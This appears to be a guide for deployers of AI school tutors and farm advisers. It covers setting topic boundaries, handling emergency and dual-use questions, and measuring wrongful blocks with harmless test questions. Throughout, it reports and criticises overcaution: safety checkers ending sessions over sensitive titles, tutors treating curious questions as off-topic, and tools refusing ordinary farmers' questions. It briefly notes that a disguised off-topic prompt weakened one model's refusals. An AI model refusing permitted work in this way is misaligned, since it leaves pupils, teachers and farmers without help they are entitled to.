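Practical work is different because the right precautions depend on the room, the equipment and the class. Oak National Academy's *Aila's safety guardrails* says that Aila, a lesson-planning assistant for teachers in England, doesn't plan lessons that need specific health and safety guidance. For science, Aila refers teachers to CLEAPSS, an advisory service for practical work in schools. Oak set this limit because AI can get such guidance wrong, not because the guidance is dangerous to know. A tutor for pupils can likewise explain why chemists wear goggles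 but leave the risk assessment to the teacher.

A farm adviser has an unusually good official source in the pesticide label, which sets out the permitted crops, doses and precautions. If a farmer asks how long to keep children out of a sprayed field, the adviser should help find the answer on the label and explain it. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* recommends citing labels or official material and never suggesting an off-label dose or an unclear mixture. When a farmer describes a crop disease only in words, the paper recommends that the system list possibilities and ways to check them, then advise the farmer to have the diagnosis confirmed locally.

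EU law requires farmers to notify the authorities immediately if they suspect certain serious animal diseases. An adviser that covers livestock should therefore recognise a possible case and give the authorities' contact details before discussing what else it could be. It can then explain how such diseases spread and why the farmer should keep animals and visitors apart while waiting for the vet.

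Some fertilisers are also explosives precursors. The EU's Regulation 2019/1148 restricts the sale of certain precursors to the general public but lets professional users buy them, including part-time farmers. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, and farmers must report significant losses or thefts within 24 hours of discovering them. The regulation controls who can get the product but doesn't restrict ordinary advice on feeding crops, so a farm adviser has no reason to avoid the subject. It should answer questions about application rates and storage, refer a farmer with missing stock to the national contact point, and refuse to help anyone alter the product or avoid the checks.

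Parts of the biology tutor's syllabus sound alarming. AQA's GCSE biology course covers disease-causing viruses and bacteria, vaccination and antibiotic resistance. Students also grow harmless bacteria to see how antiseptics or antibiotics affect them. A tutor that refused every question about growing microbes couldn't help with that experiment. The biology tutor can explain why students sterilise their equipment and seal the dishes, while the teacher supplies the organism and the procedure.

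### Questions about safety, history, poisoning and disease

A cautious deployer that excluded these subjects altogether, because they contain most of the alarming words, would make its users less safe. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may be about to clean a bathroom, and if the system refuses to answer, they will have to find out from the label or by accident. The history of chemical weapons should also stay in scope, because pupils can't understand why countries banned these weapons without learning what they did to people.

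The hardest of these questions concern poisoning, since a poisoner might also want to know the symptoms. But a victim mostly needs different information from an attacker, such as the warning signs, whom to call and what to do until help arrives. A tutor or farm adviser never has to supply what an attacker would want, such as a harmful amount or a way to avoid detection. A short emergency answer therefore helps an attacker very little, and someone could die without it.

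Emergency advice should override the topic boundary, as with the farmer who feels ill after spraying. When KrishokTech detects poisoning, it stops ordinary processing and gives the national emergency number. Aila doesn't plan first-aid lessons, because accuracy is essential and AI advice may be out of date. That is sensible for lesson planning, when the teacher has time to consult the Red Cross. But if a pupil has just breathed something in, the tutor should give the emergency number first and limit any further advice to what an official source recommends.

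### Why a syllabus makes a poor list of permitted topics

An obvious way to set a tutor's scope is to limit it to the syllabus. *MinorBench* (2025) reports interviews with two science teachers who had tried chatbots in class and seen pupils ask off-topic questions. The teachers concluded that schools needed tools restricted to the syllabus, along with supervision and content filters. That is a reasonable way to keep 13-year-olds away from sexual content.

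Limiting a tutor to the syllabus works badly for a curious student. AQA covers vaccination at GCSE but leaves the effect of changing antigens, the molecules that the immune system recognises, to A-level, two years later. A 15-year-old who asks why the flu vaccine changes every year is therefore asking about something outside the GCSE syllabus. A good teacher would be delighted by the question, but an AI tutor might treat it as off topic, and also as suspicious because it is about how a virus escapes immunity.

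A topic can also be on the syllabus of another subject. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a teacher asking Aila for a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction". A separate AI model checks each part of the lesson as Aila produces it, without seeing the teacher's request. It may classify the title as toxic and end the session before Aila writes anything else. If the same model checks the finished lesson, it may only flag the content for sensitive handling, because the lesson covers religious and ethical arguments that belong in GCSE religious studies.

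Clark and colleagues made the checker oversensitive because some of the lessons are for five-year-olds. They also found difficult cases among lessons that schools teach outside the national curriculum, such as outdoor skills. Digital Green's app for farmers had the same limitation. The Rockefeller Foundation reports that an early version relied entirely on a curated set of expert content and failed to answer many farmers' questions.

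A syllabus is more useful as a list of topics the tutor must always be able to answer questions about. For other questions in the same subject, the tutor can give a general explanation and mention that it goes beyond the course. It would decline only requests for actionable help with something harmful, whether or not the topic was on the syllabus. The tutor can then answer the flu question well, though it will sometimes spend a few minutes on material that won't be in the exam.

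### A test with harmless questions

A deployer can measure how often its product wrongly blocks people without asking it anything dangerous. Teachers or agronomists can write harmless questions close to the boundary, such as the ones about flu vaccines and about children and the sprayed field. Real questions are the best starting point, because users rarely phrase things as a textbook would. Reza and colleagues collected 1,000 questions from farmers for the KrishokChat benchmark, including 300 from field interviews, and many were short, colloquial or incomplete.

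Before seeing how the product responds, the writers should record which of the four responses they expect to each question. A second teacher or agronomist then labels the same questions independently. If their labels often differ from the writers', the scope boundary is probably unclear, and the deployer should rewrite it before attributing errors to the model.

Next, the deployer tests every question on the complete product, with the same instructions, textbook chapters, filters and cloud service that real users will get. The cloud service matters because Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier reached Anthropic's own platform before it reached Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. For each failure, the deployer records whether its own filter, the model or the provider blocked the answer, and counts an empty reply as a block.

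If the product blocks none of 300 questions, the true block rate could still be above zero. Call that rate *p*. The chance that 300 independent questions all get through is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, and setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the product blocks none of the 300 questions, the 95% upper bound on its rate of wrongful blocks is about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. If it blocks one, the bound rises to about 1.6%. At a rate of 1%, a service that handles 10,000 such questions a week would wrongly block 100 of them, so a school publisher might want a larger test.

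Small tests leave much more uncertainty about how often a tool refuses harmless questions. The high-risk filter in KrishokTech flagged none of 15 harmless questions, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 18%. The 170 questions that passed the crop check give a much tighter upper limit of about 1.7%. *AI Tools Show Lacking When it comes to Agricultural Decision-Making* (2026) reports that researchers at Penn State Extension gave eight AI tools ten practical questions about growing cucumbers. Ten questions from a horticulture expert can reveal bad advice, but a tool that answered all of them might still refuse a quarter of cucumber growers.

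The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If a teacher writes 30 questions and has a model rephrase each one ten times, the test may contain little more information than the original 30, for which the bound is about 10%. Rephrasings still help check how the system handles variations in spelling and dialect, but the deployer should count each question and its rephrasings as one question.

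The deployer can't measure the block rate across all lessons using only questions near the boundary, so it also needs a random sample of everyday questions. Even that sample can miss a small topic that the system blocks completely. If only one question in 500 concerns the immune system, a random sample of 300 will miss the topic more than half the time. Teachers should add several questions on every unit of the course and check the results for each unit separately.

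A product that answers everything would pass this test, so the deployer should also check that the tutor declines harmless off-topic requests, and that the farm adviser asks which crop the user means if the question doesn't say, or refers a suspected disease to a vet. Some tests should run over several turns, because Lei and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions in one test but only 53% after it had accepted a disguised off-topic question.

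After launch, reviewing a sample of real conversations can reveal questions the deployer didn't think to test. The teachers in *MinorBench* thought it unfeasible to read every pupil's chat. In 2024, O'Reilly's *Generative AI for Farming* reported that Digital Green reviewed 15% of its usage logs by hand and kept testing its system against a set of expert questions and answers. The deployer should also rerun its test questions whenever it or the provider changes the model or a filter.

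Qualified specialists, such as the provider's safety team or an outside biosecurity organisation, should run any tests with hazardous content. A publisher's staff would have trouble judging whether an answer was dangerous, and a good set of test questions could itself be sensitive. Many weapons questions in a short time from the publisher's account might also trigger the provider's warnings and get the tutor suspended. The publisher can instead ask the provider what share of dangerous requests its safeguards miss, and what kind of test produced that figure.
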